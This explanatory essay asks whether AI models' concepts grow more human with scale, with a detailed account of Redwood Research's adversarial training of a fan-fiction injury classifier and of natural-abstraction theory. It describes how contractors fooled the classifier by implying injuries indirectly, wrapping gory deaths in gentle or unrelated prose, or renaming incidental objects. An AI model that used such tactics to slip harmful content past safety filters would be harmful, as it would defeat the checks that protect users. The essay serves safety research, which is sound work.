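# Do large models' concepts become more human as they scale, and do safety classifiers generalise better as a result?

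## What does it mean for a model's concept to be alien?

Large AI models learn to sort their inputs into kinds without being given a list of those kinds. A language model trained to predict the next word treats some sentences as alike and others as different, and an image model trained to label photographs does the same with images. Researchers disagree about how closely these groupings resemble the ones people use, and about whether the resemblance grows as models get larger. Much of the practical interest in these questions comes from safety classifiers, which are models, or parts of models, that decide whether a text or image falls in a forbidden category such as violence. Companies that run chatbots use them to block harmful requests and answers.

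OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way of building a safety classifier. Staff write a policy, collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under it, and train the classifier on the examples. The classifier never sees the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples share and how they differ from the safe ones, and more than one rule will always fit a finite set of examples. A newer kind of classifier, the guard model, is a separate language model that developers have trained or instructed to classify content for safety. OpenAI's version reads the written policy alongside each text. This removes some of the guessing, but the model still has to connect the word "violence" in the policy to the right concept. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform those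 that read the policy.

A concept is whatever a person or a model uses to treat some cases as alike and others as different. Violence in stories is a convenient running example, because most readers recognise it at once but few could define it. A reader who groups a stabbing with a poisoning, and keeps both apart from a game of chess, is using a concept of violence. An ontology is the whole set of concepts a person or a model uses to describe the world. A reader's ontology includes characters, bodies, motives and pain, while a crude text filter's might include only words and how often they occur. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago site, points out that one agent can hold several ontologies, since people think about tables and chairs, and some of them also think about atoms.

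A model's counterpart to a thought about a sentence is a representation, the pattern of numbers (activations) that stands for an input. A feature is a property of the input that the model computes and uses, and researchers often find it as a direction in the representations. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adapt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether a pattern counts as a representation. The property "someone gets hurt" can illustrate these tests.

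- The activations must carry information about injury, enough for a researcher to train a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes another model's internal activations as its input.
- The model must use that information, so that deleting it makes the model worse at its task, for instance at continuing the story sensibly.
- The activations must be able to misrepresent. If a researcher copies the relevant activations from an injury sentence into a harmless one, the model should become more likely to treat the harmless one as an injury.

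A successful probe passes only the first of these tests. The information may be there while the model does nothing with it.

### Unfamiliar concepts and untranslatable ones

An alien concept is one that helps a model predict but matches no category people have or can readily learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw machine concepts and human concepts as two overlapping circles. Concepts that fall only in the machine's circle are unfamiliar to people, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi call them alien only if they affect the model's computation and nobody could translate them into human terms. People could learn the rest with effort or a good explanation. Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, said he had learned more from image models than he ever needed to know about telling dog breeds apart (in a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, posted by Evan Hubinger as evhub, 2019).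 Those features were new to him, but he could understand them.

Calling a concept alien if people can't readily learn it sets a lower bar than calling it alien only if they could never understand it. The lower bar seems right for classifiers, because a moderator who must check a decision this afternoon can't use a concept that takes ten years of study to understand. It is unknown whether any concept meets the higher bar. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the conjecture that humans can understand everything important in such models, and they say that they offer no argument for its truth.

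### Three ways to miss a violent sentence

People often call a model's concept alien when they have only seen a strange mistake, but strange mistakes have several causes. Scott Alexander separates two of them in *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about a project that trained a classifier to detect injuries in fan fiction. An AI trained not to commit murder might sell food laced with arsenic because it does not know that arsenic kills. Or it might know that children are human but have learned only "do not murder adults", because no child appeared in its training examples. Alexander expects the ignorance to disappear as AIs become more capable, since an AI capable enough to be dangerous probably understands poison. He sees no such guarantee for the wrongly learned category. This second cause needs to be split in two, which gives three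 kinds of failure.

**The model lacks the human concept.** In one of the project's stories, Jackie races to press a button before a timer runs out and a crate crushes her legs. The next sentence is "Unfortunately, the timer ran out", and the classifier missed the injury. Alexander thinks the model was too weak to work out what happened to Jackie. He may be right, but we can't tell from the score alone, because a model that followed the plot would give the same result if the classifier built on it responded mainly to words for wounds and blood.

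**The model has a similar concept with different boundaries.** The project's labellers needed eight pages of rules for the edge cases. Hurting a zombie or a skeleton did not count as violence, hurting a vampire did, and injuring an AI was allowed. Neither a model nor a person would guess all these rules from the word "violence". People who define violence for practical use also disagree with each other. In *Benchmarking Violent Scenes Detection in Movies*, Demarty, Ionescu and colleagues had annotators mark the same 18 Hollywood films under two definitions. The first, "physical violence or accident resulting in injury or pain", covered 12% of the shots. It included a man cutting himself shaving but excluded dead bodies if the film did not show the death. The second, "physical violence one would not let an eight-year-old see", covered 21.45%. The most violent film was *Kill Bill* under the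 first definition and *Saving Private Ryan* under the second. Given the two percentages, at least 9.45% of the shots, about 3,100, were violent under one definition and not the other. Some of that gap reflects annotation practice, since the teams differed and marked longer stretches under the second definition. Still, measuring how far a model is from "the human concept" first requires specifying which definition is meant and who applies it.

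**The model has the concept, but the trained classifier uses something else.** Suppose every violent story in the training set contains a weapon and no other story does. A classifier that detects weapons then fits the examples as well as one that detects harm, but it will mark as safe a story in which a nurse withholds a patient's medicine. The underlying model may still fully represent the patient's suffering. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) cites earlier evidence that the set of classifiers a training method searches may well contain one very close to the correct rule, even for unfamiliar data. Training can still select a different one.

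These problems need different remedies. If the model lacks knowledge, a larger model should help. If the concept's boundaries are disputed, developers need a clearer definition and more labelled edge cases. If the classifier ignores a concept the model already has, enlarging the model may not help, and developers have to change the training examples or how they read the model's activations.

### How the gaps add up

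A short piece of mathematics keeps these failures apart. Let h be the human category, which gives each text a yes or a no. Let c be the verdict of the model's nearest concept and f the verdict of the trained classifier. Write P(f ≠ h) for the chance that classifier and human category disagree on a text drawn at random. Then

P(f ≠ h) ≤ P(f ≠ c) + P(c ≠ h)

and

P(f ≠ h) ≥ |P(f ≠ c) − P(c ≠ h)|.

If f and h give different answers about a text, c must differ from at least one of them. The classifier's errors therefore all fall on texts where f differs from c or c differs from h, so its error rate is at most the sum of the probabilities of those two disagreements. Applying the same rule to f and c, with h in the middle, and rearranging gives the lower limit. For yes-or-no verdicts, the error rate is exactly the sum of the two probabilities minus twice the probability that both disagreements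 occur on the same text, because f and h agree wherever both differ from c.

The upper limit is a standard tool of learning theory. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022) credits it to two 2007 papers, by Crammer and colleagues and by Ben-David and colleagues, and *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves it for any distribution of inputs. These papers compare classifiers with each other. Using a model's inner concept, c, as the middle term is an extra step that needs care because nobody observes c directly. Researchers have to estimate it by questioning or probing the model, and different methods may yield a different c.

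As an invented example, suppose that on text like the training stories, f and c disagree 0.1% of the time, and so do c and h. The classifier's error is then at most 0.2%, or 2,000 mistakes in a million texts. Now suppose there is a distribution shift, meaning that the classifier meets inputs that differ from its training data, such as news reports or slang. If c and h disagree on 1% of the new texts, the model's concept is still close to the human one. But if f and c disagree on 30%, the error is between 29% and 31%, and making the concept perfect would bring it to exactly 30%. If instead f and c disagree on 1% and c and h on 30%, the limits are the same, but the fault lies in the concept. The two cases look identical on the familiar stories. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) derives related conditions that are together enough for a classifier to carry over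 to new data: its error on the old data is small, the old and new inputs are close, and so are the rules that correctly label them.

The inequality also applies to the films. The two definitions of violence differ on 9.45% of the shots, so any concept must differ from one or the other on at least 4.7%.

Overall error can mislead when violence is rare. If one story in a thousand contains violence, a filter that never flags anything has an error of only 0.1%. Since the inequality holds for any distribution, we can apply it to violent texts alone, where the error is the fraction that the filter misses.

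### When someone searches for the mistake

All of this concerns averages, which weight each text by how often it appears. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) contrasts average performance with settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. It attributes such failures to inputs that differ from the training data, adversaries, and events too rare to appear in ordinary training.

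A test can miss a failure simply because the failure is rare. If a failure occurs once in ten million requests, a trial of ten thousand requests has about one chance in a thousand of catching it, but a service that handles a billion will produce about a hundred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest failure probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested.

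An adversarial example is an input that someone has built or searched for so that a classifier gets it wrong while people still judge it correctly. The attacker needs only one text on which f and h disagree, however rare such texts are, as long as it can be found in reasonable time. That text may then be reused many times. The injury classifier of Ziegler and colleagues missed only 2 of 2,447 injurious passages on familiar text, yet people with a helper tool took about 26 minutes on average to find a new failure.

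Guarantees for ordinary distribution shift do not carry over to texts chosen by an attacker. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* bounds the extra error on new data by looking for a rival classifier that agrees with the trained one on the old data and disagrees with it as much as possible on the new. The bound assumes that, from the old data to the new, the trained classifier's error rises no more than its disagreement with the rival. This is plausible under ordinary shift because nobody chose the true labels to contradict the classifier, but an attacker looks for texts whose true labels do contradict it.

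Some writers take adversarial examples as direct evidence about concepts. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes a small printed patch that makes image models label whatever lies next to it a toaster, and argues that a network with all and only human concepts could not be fooled this way. It also gives the example of a texture typical of sweaters, which predicts sweaters well, so a model can depend on it even though people do not. People could learn to look for this texture, though, so it is unfamiliar but hardly alien. And a fooled classifier proves only that f and h differ on that input, so the model's own concept may have been sound.

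### Three courses as models grow

Scale means a model's size and the data and computing power used to train it. As scale grows, the gap between c and h could take one of three courses. First, it could shrink until models differ from people about as much as people differ from each other. The classifier would then improve only if the gap between f and c shrank too.

Models' concepts may become neither more nor less human with scale. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that people share concepts partly because they must communicate with each other, and that training has not required this of networks, which gives a reason to doubt that networks learn human concepts by default. The argument is stronger for image classifiers than for language models, which learn from text that people wrote to communicate.

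The gap between models' concepts and human ones could also shrink and then widen again. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah expects this to happen, with the widening starting somewhere around human-level performance. It may not happen for every category. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that it is unlikely for dogs, tables and people, because there may be no better way to identify them than by the features people already use. It is very likely for physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts with better ones. Violence in stories seems closer to the everyday categories, but a classifier for dangerous chemistry or biology research may have to work with concepts more like those of physics and mathematics.

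## What happened when a model was taught the category of injury?

In 2021 Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, began trying to teach a model to recognise physical injury in fan fiction so reliably that nobody could find a case it got wrong. Fan fiction is stories that amateurs write about characters from published books and films. Injury stood in for the kind of catastrophe that a future AI system must never cause. Ordinary people recognise injury easily, but nobody can write a formal rule for it. Ziegler and colleagues presented the result in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their models are tiny by present standards, so the numbers are out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it tested the same classifiers both on random stories and against people hunting for mistakes.

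### The generator, the filter and the guide

The system had two parts, a generator and a classifier. The generator was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. Redwood had trained it further on the beginning of an alphabetically ordered archive of fan fiction, so stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy, dominated this extra training data. The classifier, a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters, estimated the chance that the fourth sentence added an injury. If this score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator wrote another, up to a hundred times.

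The classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, about 10% of them injurious. Injuries are rare even in spy stories, so staff used hand-made rules to find likely passages, such as looking for the word "sliced" near a weapon but not near bread. More than a hundred people labelled snippets, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels.

Ziegler and colleagues' core rule for labellers was that, on the most natural reading, the last sentence had to introduce a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveal that an injury already in the story was worse than expected. Illness and death counted as injuries, and any injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and to have begun by the end of the sentence.

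This did not settle every case, which is why the eight-page guide covered zombies and vampires. According to Astral Codex Ten, the guide also counted injuries to dragons, elves and werewolves. The word "living" can't explain the list, since vampires and zombies are both undead but were treated differently. Redwood had to decide, so the classifier partly had to learn Redwood's own convention.

The labellers' disagreements give a rough idea of how large that part was. Two people labelled each of 100,033 random snippets and disagreed on only 391, or 0.39%. But most snippets were obviously harmless, and only 2,447 contained an injury, so there was about one disagreement for every six snippets with an injury. The labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the passages that people had written to fool the classifier.

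### Training on its own failures

The baseline classifier was trained only on ordinary snippets. Contractors then tried to fool it in rounds. They first wrote descriptions of injuries from scratch on a web page that displayed the classifier's score, and submitted those that scored below 5%, which added 1,492 training examples. Next, GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, reworded the successful passages, which added 12,514 examples. Finally, contractors edited violent passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904.

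After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one they added, so that all four classifiers learned from the same number of snippets. The labellers judged that only about a third of the 18,910 added snippets contained an injury, and that 21% of GPT-3's rewordings did.

Ziegler told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that automated attacks repeatedly ran into the problem that people had to check every altered passage. A program can alter a passage until the classifier accepts it, but somebody still has to judge whether it describes an injury. If another model could judge that reliably, Redwood should have been using that model as its classifier.

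The low miss rate depended heavily on the threshold. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which raters preferred filtered sentences about as often as unfiltered ones, with the lower bound of the confidence interval at 48% or higher. For the four classifiers, this threshold was between 0.17% and 0.21%. The final classifier then also rejected 24.5% of harmless sentences, and by the test counts, only about one in eleven of the sentences it rejected contained an injury. Because the filter rejected so many harmless sentences, its low miss rate is weak evidence that it learned where the category's boundary lies.

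A filter this cautious does little harm to fiction because a story can continue in so many ways. In one bomb scene that Alexander reproduces in Astral Codex Ten, the only continuation that passed was an author's note. Ziegler agreed with Filan that so strict a filter would probably not work for a task with fewer acceptable answers. Customers would soon complain if a company blocked a quarter of their harmless requests.

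### Rare by chance, easy to find on purpose

Without a filter, 2.4% of the generator's continuations contained an injury. With the baseline classifier, Ziegler and colleagues estimate the rate at 0.003%, or about one story in 33,000. This eight-hundredfold reduction came from ordinary labels and a strict threshold, before the classifier was trained on any examples designed to make it fail. They estimate the final classifier's rate at 0.0022%, or about one in 45,000. Each estimate is based on two missed injuries, and the 95% intervals (0 to 0.007% and 0 to 0.0056%) overlap too much for the difference to be meaningful.

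These estimates include a correction that any system of this kind needs. Suppose nine in ten continuations of some opening hurt somebody. The generator will write about ten before one passes, and nine of the ten are chances for the filter to slip. A simple count of misses among accepted sentences would give such openings too little weight. The researchers therefore gave each accepted sentence the weight

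w = 1/p,

where p is the fraction of 100 fresh continuations of the same opening that the classifier accepts. Here p is 0.1 and the weight is 10. The failure rate is the total weight of the accepted sentences that contain an injury, divided by the total weight of all accepted sentences. One miss after a very violent opening can therefore raise the rate a good deal, and the researchers warn that their sample probably lacked a few such misses. The true rate could be substantially higher.

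Contractors trying to fool the same classifiers took an average of 13 minutes with the tool to find an injury that the baseline classifier missed, and 26 minutes to find one that the final classifier missed. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes.

Someone reading the final system's stories at random, at ten seconds each, would need about 125 hours to find one failure, while an attacker deliberately looking for one needed less than half an hour. Retraining doubled the attackers' time but did not change the random failure rate. Ziegler told Filan that in hindsight this was not very surprising. The attackers' passages looked little like the generator's, so training on them was of limited use for catching the generator's failures.

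Even the random test was narrow. Filan pointed out that injuries in *Alice in Wonderland* or *Animorphs*, a series about children who turn into animals, might look different from those in spy stories. Ziegler agreed that the figures might cover only a very particular kind of injury.

### The injuries that got through

The random test found only four stories that one or more of the four classifiers missed. The researchers judged one clearly injurious because it mentioned a character who had died, and the final classifier caught it. That classifier missed a remark that an old friend had looked unwell and a mention of somebody's past life. The researchers commented that the friend could have been drunk, and that a past life only technically implies a death.

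Attackers wrote two broad kinds of passage. In some, the reader had to infer the injury, for instance from an agreed code phrase or a dead parent's presence in the afterlife. Others described a gruesome injury outright but surrounded it with a gentle scene or an unrelated kind of writing.

Contractors mostly produced indirect examples, especially against the later classifiers. One researcher rated the severity of ten examples per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and found those from the later rounds somewhat milder. With one rater and forty passages, this is only suggestive. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found flagrant failures. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports an unmistakable death, found in about 40 minutes, to which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of injury. The figure of 26 minutes is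 therefore mostly the time needed to find a borderline case. A skilled attacker needed longer to find a blatant one, but not prohibitively long.

### Redwood takes back its optimism

Redwood Research announced its results in May 2022 in a hopeful tone. A reader replied that doubling the time an attack takes is a modest gain when the aim is to make attacks practically impossible. In September Redwood largely conceded the point, calling the first post's tone "too positive". It said it regretted the misleading impression and added a notice to the original post. The project had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and it "fell well short of that target".

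The same post does not call the project a proof of failure, since poor training choices could explain the results. That seems fair. The experiment showed that one small classifier, trained in one way, failed on inputs that people could find. It is much harder to tell whether those failures came from the model's concept of injury, and the proposed explanations describe quite different problems.

### What went wrong?

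Some misses seem to come from a lack of understanding. A model has to follow a story quite well to recognise that a message about the weather means somebody is wounded. Ziegler and colleagues thought that many failures most likely came from limited capability and that larger models would do substantially better. But they did not expect size to fundamentally change the situation, because the best models at the time still failed to understand many things that people understand.

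The classifier gave very high scores to open descriptions of death in ordinary action scenes, so an inability to recognise death is a poor explanation for why it missed deaths stated outright elsewhere. Something about the surrounding text must have mattered. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suspects that romance or advertising copy around the injury made the passage look less like a "violent action scene" and more like another genre. When he attacked the classifier himself, he could lower the score by renaming an aircraft, which has no bearing on whether anyone gets hurt. This fits a classifier that had learned cues that accompany injury in the training stories.

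The scores alone can't show whether the underlying model also lacked the concept. A probe on DeBERTa's activations for the missed passages might have settled that.

The choice of labels also had problems, for which Redwood Research blames itself. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, so they drifted towards borderline injuries. Many also found a simple trick and kept using it, because Redwood updated the model only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. It now thinks it should have retrained the model after each of many small batches and rewarded contractors for finding the model's most blatant failures.

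One follow-up result makes the doubling from 13 to 26 minutes look less impressive. At a cut-off of 50%, the classifier classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted passages as harmless, although labellers had marked most of them as injurious. At the strict threshold near 0.2%, the classifier trained on such passages missed very few of them. Training had apparently raised their scores from very low to low. Redwood Research suspects that much of the gain came from recognising its attackers' writing style, which would help little with injuries described in other styles.

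The researchers tried to fix this by including the adversarial examples three to five times as often. They saw an effect close to zero, though they kept no rigorous record. Too little variety or too small a model seems a more likely cause. When they answered the sceptical reader, they leaned towards model size, saying that 4,900 labels are not many for a model with 304 million parameters. They expected much bigger models to learn far more from each example, but the project never tested this.

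Finally, the definition of injury may have been too broad. Ziegler told Filan that it included a lot of ambiguous material. This did no harm in training, where it made the filter more cautious, but in the final test the classifier's errors included missed cases that many readers would argue about. A mix-up with the labelling company added to the problem, because labellers of the test passages had no "Unsure" button and had to answer yes or no. Ziegler would have preferred to test the classifier on a narrow definition that covered only real failures and train it on a broader one, with the gap between them as a safety margin.

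In terms of the error inequality, this last diagnosis means that h, the human category, was blurred. That explains the friend who looked unwell, but neither it nor ignorance can explain the flagrant deaths, on which nobody disagrees. Those deaths are better evidence that the classifier had learned some other rule, or had learned the right one too weakly to apply it in unfamiliar contexts. They still aren't evidence of an alien concept, because the classifier may have relied on genre, a human idea that a hurried editor skimming for violence might also use.

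### The same passage, put to GPT-3

Quintin Pope, a reader of the September post, tried one of the flagrant failures on GPT-3. GPT-3 did not reliably find violence or injury when he simply asked whether the text contained any, but it correctly identified the fatal violence when he asked it to go through the text step by step.

GPT-3 evidently had the knowledge needed to recognise the death but did not use it when answering directly. This small result suggests that a larger model may have a concept that it does not use in a quick answer, which should worry developers who put a simple classifier on top of a capable model. The result was fragile, though. Pope had adjusted the wording of his request, and a very similar wording often led to confused reasoning, including one answer that denied any injury.

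Another comment raised a deeper problem: Redwood had found the passage by attacking its own classifier, so it was no surprise that a different model could classify it correctly. To compare the two models fairly, somebody would have to attack GPT-3 with the same tool and time how long it took to find a failure.

### A repetition that nobody seems to have published

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a modern model. Redwood itself turned to simpler tasks, such as checking whether the brackets in a string match, because the team thought it could learn faster that way, according to Ziegler, who posts as dmz. A computer can check brackets instantly and nobody disputes the answer, but for the same reason the task can't be used to study how models learn a fuzzy human category. Redwood also had little reason to rerun the injury task on a bigger model, because it regarded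 many of the misses as failures of capability and expected that fixing them with a larger model would teach it little about alignment, its real interest.

Rerunning Redwood's experiment on newer models would be useful for studying whether models' concepts are human or alien. Much of the material exists, because Redwood released its classifiers and adversarial passages. The old passages alone would be a poor test, because they target a different model and may be in a modern model's training data. Contractors would have to attack each new model afresh. Ideally, the rerun would cover several model sizes and measure separately how long contractors take to get borderline injuries and blatant ones past the classifier.

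If larger models stopped missing injuries that a reader has to infer, but attackers could still get a plainly stated death past them in half an hour, a lack of world knowledge would have been only part of the problem. Probes could then check whether the models had represented the deaths that their classifiers missed. If the only remaining failures were passages on which the labellers disagreed, the definition would be the limit, and more scale could not remove it. Researchers have since varied model size in other tests of robustness, but without the same labelling guide and the same way of timing attacks, their results can't show what went wrong here.

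It would also help to run the same attack on a guard model that has the eight-page guide in its context. If that model still missed blatant injuries, the misses would be hard to attribute to the labels.

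## Why might learners come to share human concepts, or fail to?

Any learner that is much smaller than the world has to ignore most of it. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse tracks where the cat is and which way it is running, but not how each hair moves, because noise washes out such small effects before they could matter to the mouse. A dog watching the same cat would probably keep and discard much the same information. Theorists disagree about whether this similarity holds for learners in general, and for categories as complex as violence.

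### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-known version of the optimistic view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. An abstraction here is a summary that drops detail, so it is one kind of concept. Wentworth's statement of the hypothesis, reproduced on the *Natural Abstraction* page of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, contains three claims.

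- The world can be summarised in few variables. For most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description. To predict what a computer will do, we can forget its electrons and track voltages, and then forget the exact voltages and treat the chip as a logical circuit.
- People use these summaries. Our everyday concepts, such as trees and chairs, are the short descriptions that the world allows.
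- Most capable learners find them, including learners built quite differently from people.

Any of these could be false while the others are true. For instance, the world might allow many equally good summaries, and people might use one set while machines use another.

Chan and colleagues therefore divide the last claim further, and one part is that the useful concepts are roughly discrete. A learner that watches a spinning gear could track its speed and its temperature, or it could track three times the speed plus twice the temperature. If nothing favours the separate quantities over the mixtures, there is a continuous range of concepts between any two, and two learners will rarely choose the same one. Discreteness matters a great deal for classifiers because, without it, a classifier could settle on "injury plus a little gore" as easily as on injury.

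Another argument for shared concepts is that any general learner could pick up the concepts of any other. Somebody who has never seen snow has no concept of it but forms one after a few snowfalls. If machine concepts are like this, they are only unfamiliar to us, and we could learn them unless they involve more detail than a human brain can hold.

### When can one agent translate another's concept?

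Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, try to make part of the hypothesis exact. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, which is a variable the agent does not observe. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate portions of a gas at equilibrium, the latent could be temperature, which explains why the two states resemble each other. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out hers.

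The answer uses two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

If we already know the temperature of the gas, examining one portion tells us nothing more about the other. A latent satisfies *redundancy* if each part is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

We can measure the temperature in either portion and get the same result. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent.

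Their first theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. To see why, suppose Bob's latent mediates, Alice's is redundant, and we know Bob's but are still unsure about Alice's. We could find out Alice's latent by looking at X₁, which determines it. But X₂ determines it too, so we would also learn something about X₂. This contradicts mediation, because X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once we know Bob's latent. So Bob's latent must determine Alice's.

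So if Alice's latent is natural, she can count on translation whatever mediating latent Bob uses. The second theorem is that no other kind of mediating latent gives her this guarantee. Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each mediates trivially. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent has to be a function of his in both cases, which is the redundancy condition.

Real concepts meet these conditions only roughly, so the theorems allow for error. Write H(A | B) for the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known, measured in bits, where the result of a fair coin flip has one bit. Let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about the redundant latent Λ′ after looking at one part, and ε_med the information that X₁ still carries about X₂ once the mediating latent Λ is known. Then

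H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Under a guarantee of this kind, Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's, but Bob may not use that information. The guarantee therefore covers only the first of Harding's tests for a representation.

### A coin of unknown bias

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and treats every probability of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X₁ and X₂.

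The bias mediates exactly, because once Carol knows it, the first batch gives her no information about the second. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second will almost always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. So the second batch leaves Carol unsure of the first batch's majority only if the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half, which covers 6% of the possibilities. She has close to one bit of uncertainty in that range and almost none elsewhere, so the average should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. Since ε_med is zero, the theorem implies that the bias determines the majority side to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This bound is rather loose, as a direct estimate gives about 0.04.

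If Bob thinks in terms of biases and Alice in terms of majority sides, Bob can nearly always work out what Alice would say, but Alice can't work out the bias, because "mostly heads" could mean a bias of 0.6 or 0.9. The majority side is redundant but doesn't mediate, so it is not a natural latent. The bias is nearly one if we round it to the precision that a batch can reveal.

The example shows two problems with basing a safety classifier on such a guarantee. First, the leftover uncertainty is an average, and nearly all of it comes from coins close to fair. Someone who wanted Bob to misjudge Alice's verdict could hand him a fair coin, and his guess would be no better than chance. Second, a rare category has little uncertainty to begin with. If one story in a thousand is violent, the uncertainty about whether a given story is violent is only 0.011 bits, so a translation accurate to within 0.12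 bits could miss every violent story.

### Is violence a natural latent?

A novel might have a fight in chapter three and a hospital visit in chapter five. A reader of either scene can tell that the hero was hurt, so that fact is roughly redundant. But it does not mediate between the scenes, because a reader who already knows he was hurt can still learn from the fight which leg will be in plaster. The latent that connects the two scenes is a fuller description of the injury, and "somebody was hurt" is related to it as the majority side is to the bias. By the first theorem, any agent whose latents fully explain how the scenes are related must have the information that the hero was hurt. This is a good reason to expect a model that predicts stories well to represent injury in some form.

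The argument is weaker for injuries whose consequences the story doesn't show. For example, if a story ends when the crate crushes Jackie's legs, no later scene confirms what happened.

It fails altogether for much of the boundary. Nothing in a story determines Redwood's conventions about vampires and zombies. Nor does a story alone determine what counts as "violence one would not let an eight-year-old see", which also depends on what parents worry about.

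A convention can still be a natural latent of people's behaviour. If we split Redwood's labelled snippets into two halves and each half contains enough zombies, we can infer the zombie rule from either one. A learner therefore has a reason to learn people's conventions if it has to predict how they label, talk and argue, but not if it only has to predict what happens to bodies.

Even familiar concepts divide people in this way. In the discussion under Wentworth's 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one reader listed marriage with apples and gluons as a concept that doesn't depend on who is judging. Another disagreed, because after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that the couple had never been married, while this reader would say that they had. Violence seems to be similarly mixed, with central cases that the world determines and borderline cases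 that people negotiate. If that is right, the natural abstraction hypothesis supports the hope that models will recognise stabbings, but is much less informative about the cases that fill eight pages of guidance.

### What the mathematics leaves open

Chan and colleagues wrote their critique two years before *Natural Latents*, so some of it concerns older theorems. Those theorems mostly described infinite limits, such as the information that survives over an unlimited distance. But a useful concept may describe information that doesn't travel far. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy. The theorems in *Natural Latents* answer this objection, since they apply to two finite parts of the world and include explicit error terms.

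A remaining objection is that the definitions depend on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. If we describe them by their positions, the side they are on is redundant information, because either position reveals it. We could describe them equally well by their midpoint and the distance between them, but then the side is no longer redundant, because the distance doesn't reveal it. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on a division, and nobody has shown that a language model and its users would.

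The theorems also don't account for how hard it is to extract information. Chan and colleagues give the example of one-way permutations, which scramble data in a way that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, even though the scrambled version contains all the information in the original. A network could in principle satisfy the theorems by holding the information that a character is hurt in a form that no simple probe could read, which would make it useless to a developer.

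The largest gap is that no theorem shows that learners acquire natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that they should tend to. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. Both points are plausible, and neural networks face both constraints. The mathematics also doesn't show that concepts are discrete.

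Wentworth conceded to his critics, Chan and colleagues, that he was less confident in his formal definitions than in most of his other claims. He also said that his proof of one related result was wrong and that the result had an 80% chance of being false. But he has always described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, which makes the shortage of experiments more troubling than the gaps in the proofs. When Chan and colleagues wrote, more than three years after he began, nobody had run a major test. One of the three critics later recalled that a discussion with Wentworth had revealed less disagreement than expected, though he still found Wentworth's writing about the work far too optimistic.

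### Olah's curve

Chris Olah expected models' concepts to become more human and then less so, a view he formed by looking inside image models. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger describes a graph Olah liked to draw, which plots how easy a model is to understand against how strong it is. The curve starts high because the coefficients of a very simple statistical model are easy to read. It then falls, Olah theorised, because middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. He thought stronger models could express the proper concepts, so the curve rises again until about human level. Beyond that, he expected concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien, and the curve to fall again.

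Hubinger doubted that the final decline was inevitable. He thought it might only reflect the limits of an unaided human observer, and that a person with AI assistance might keep up.

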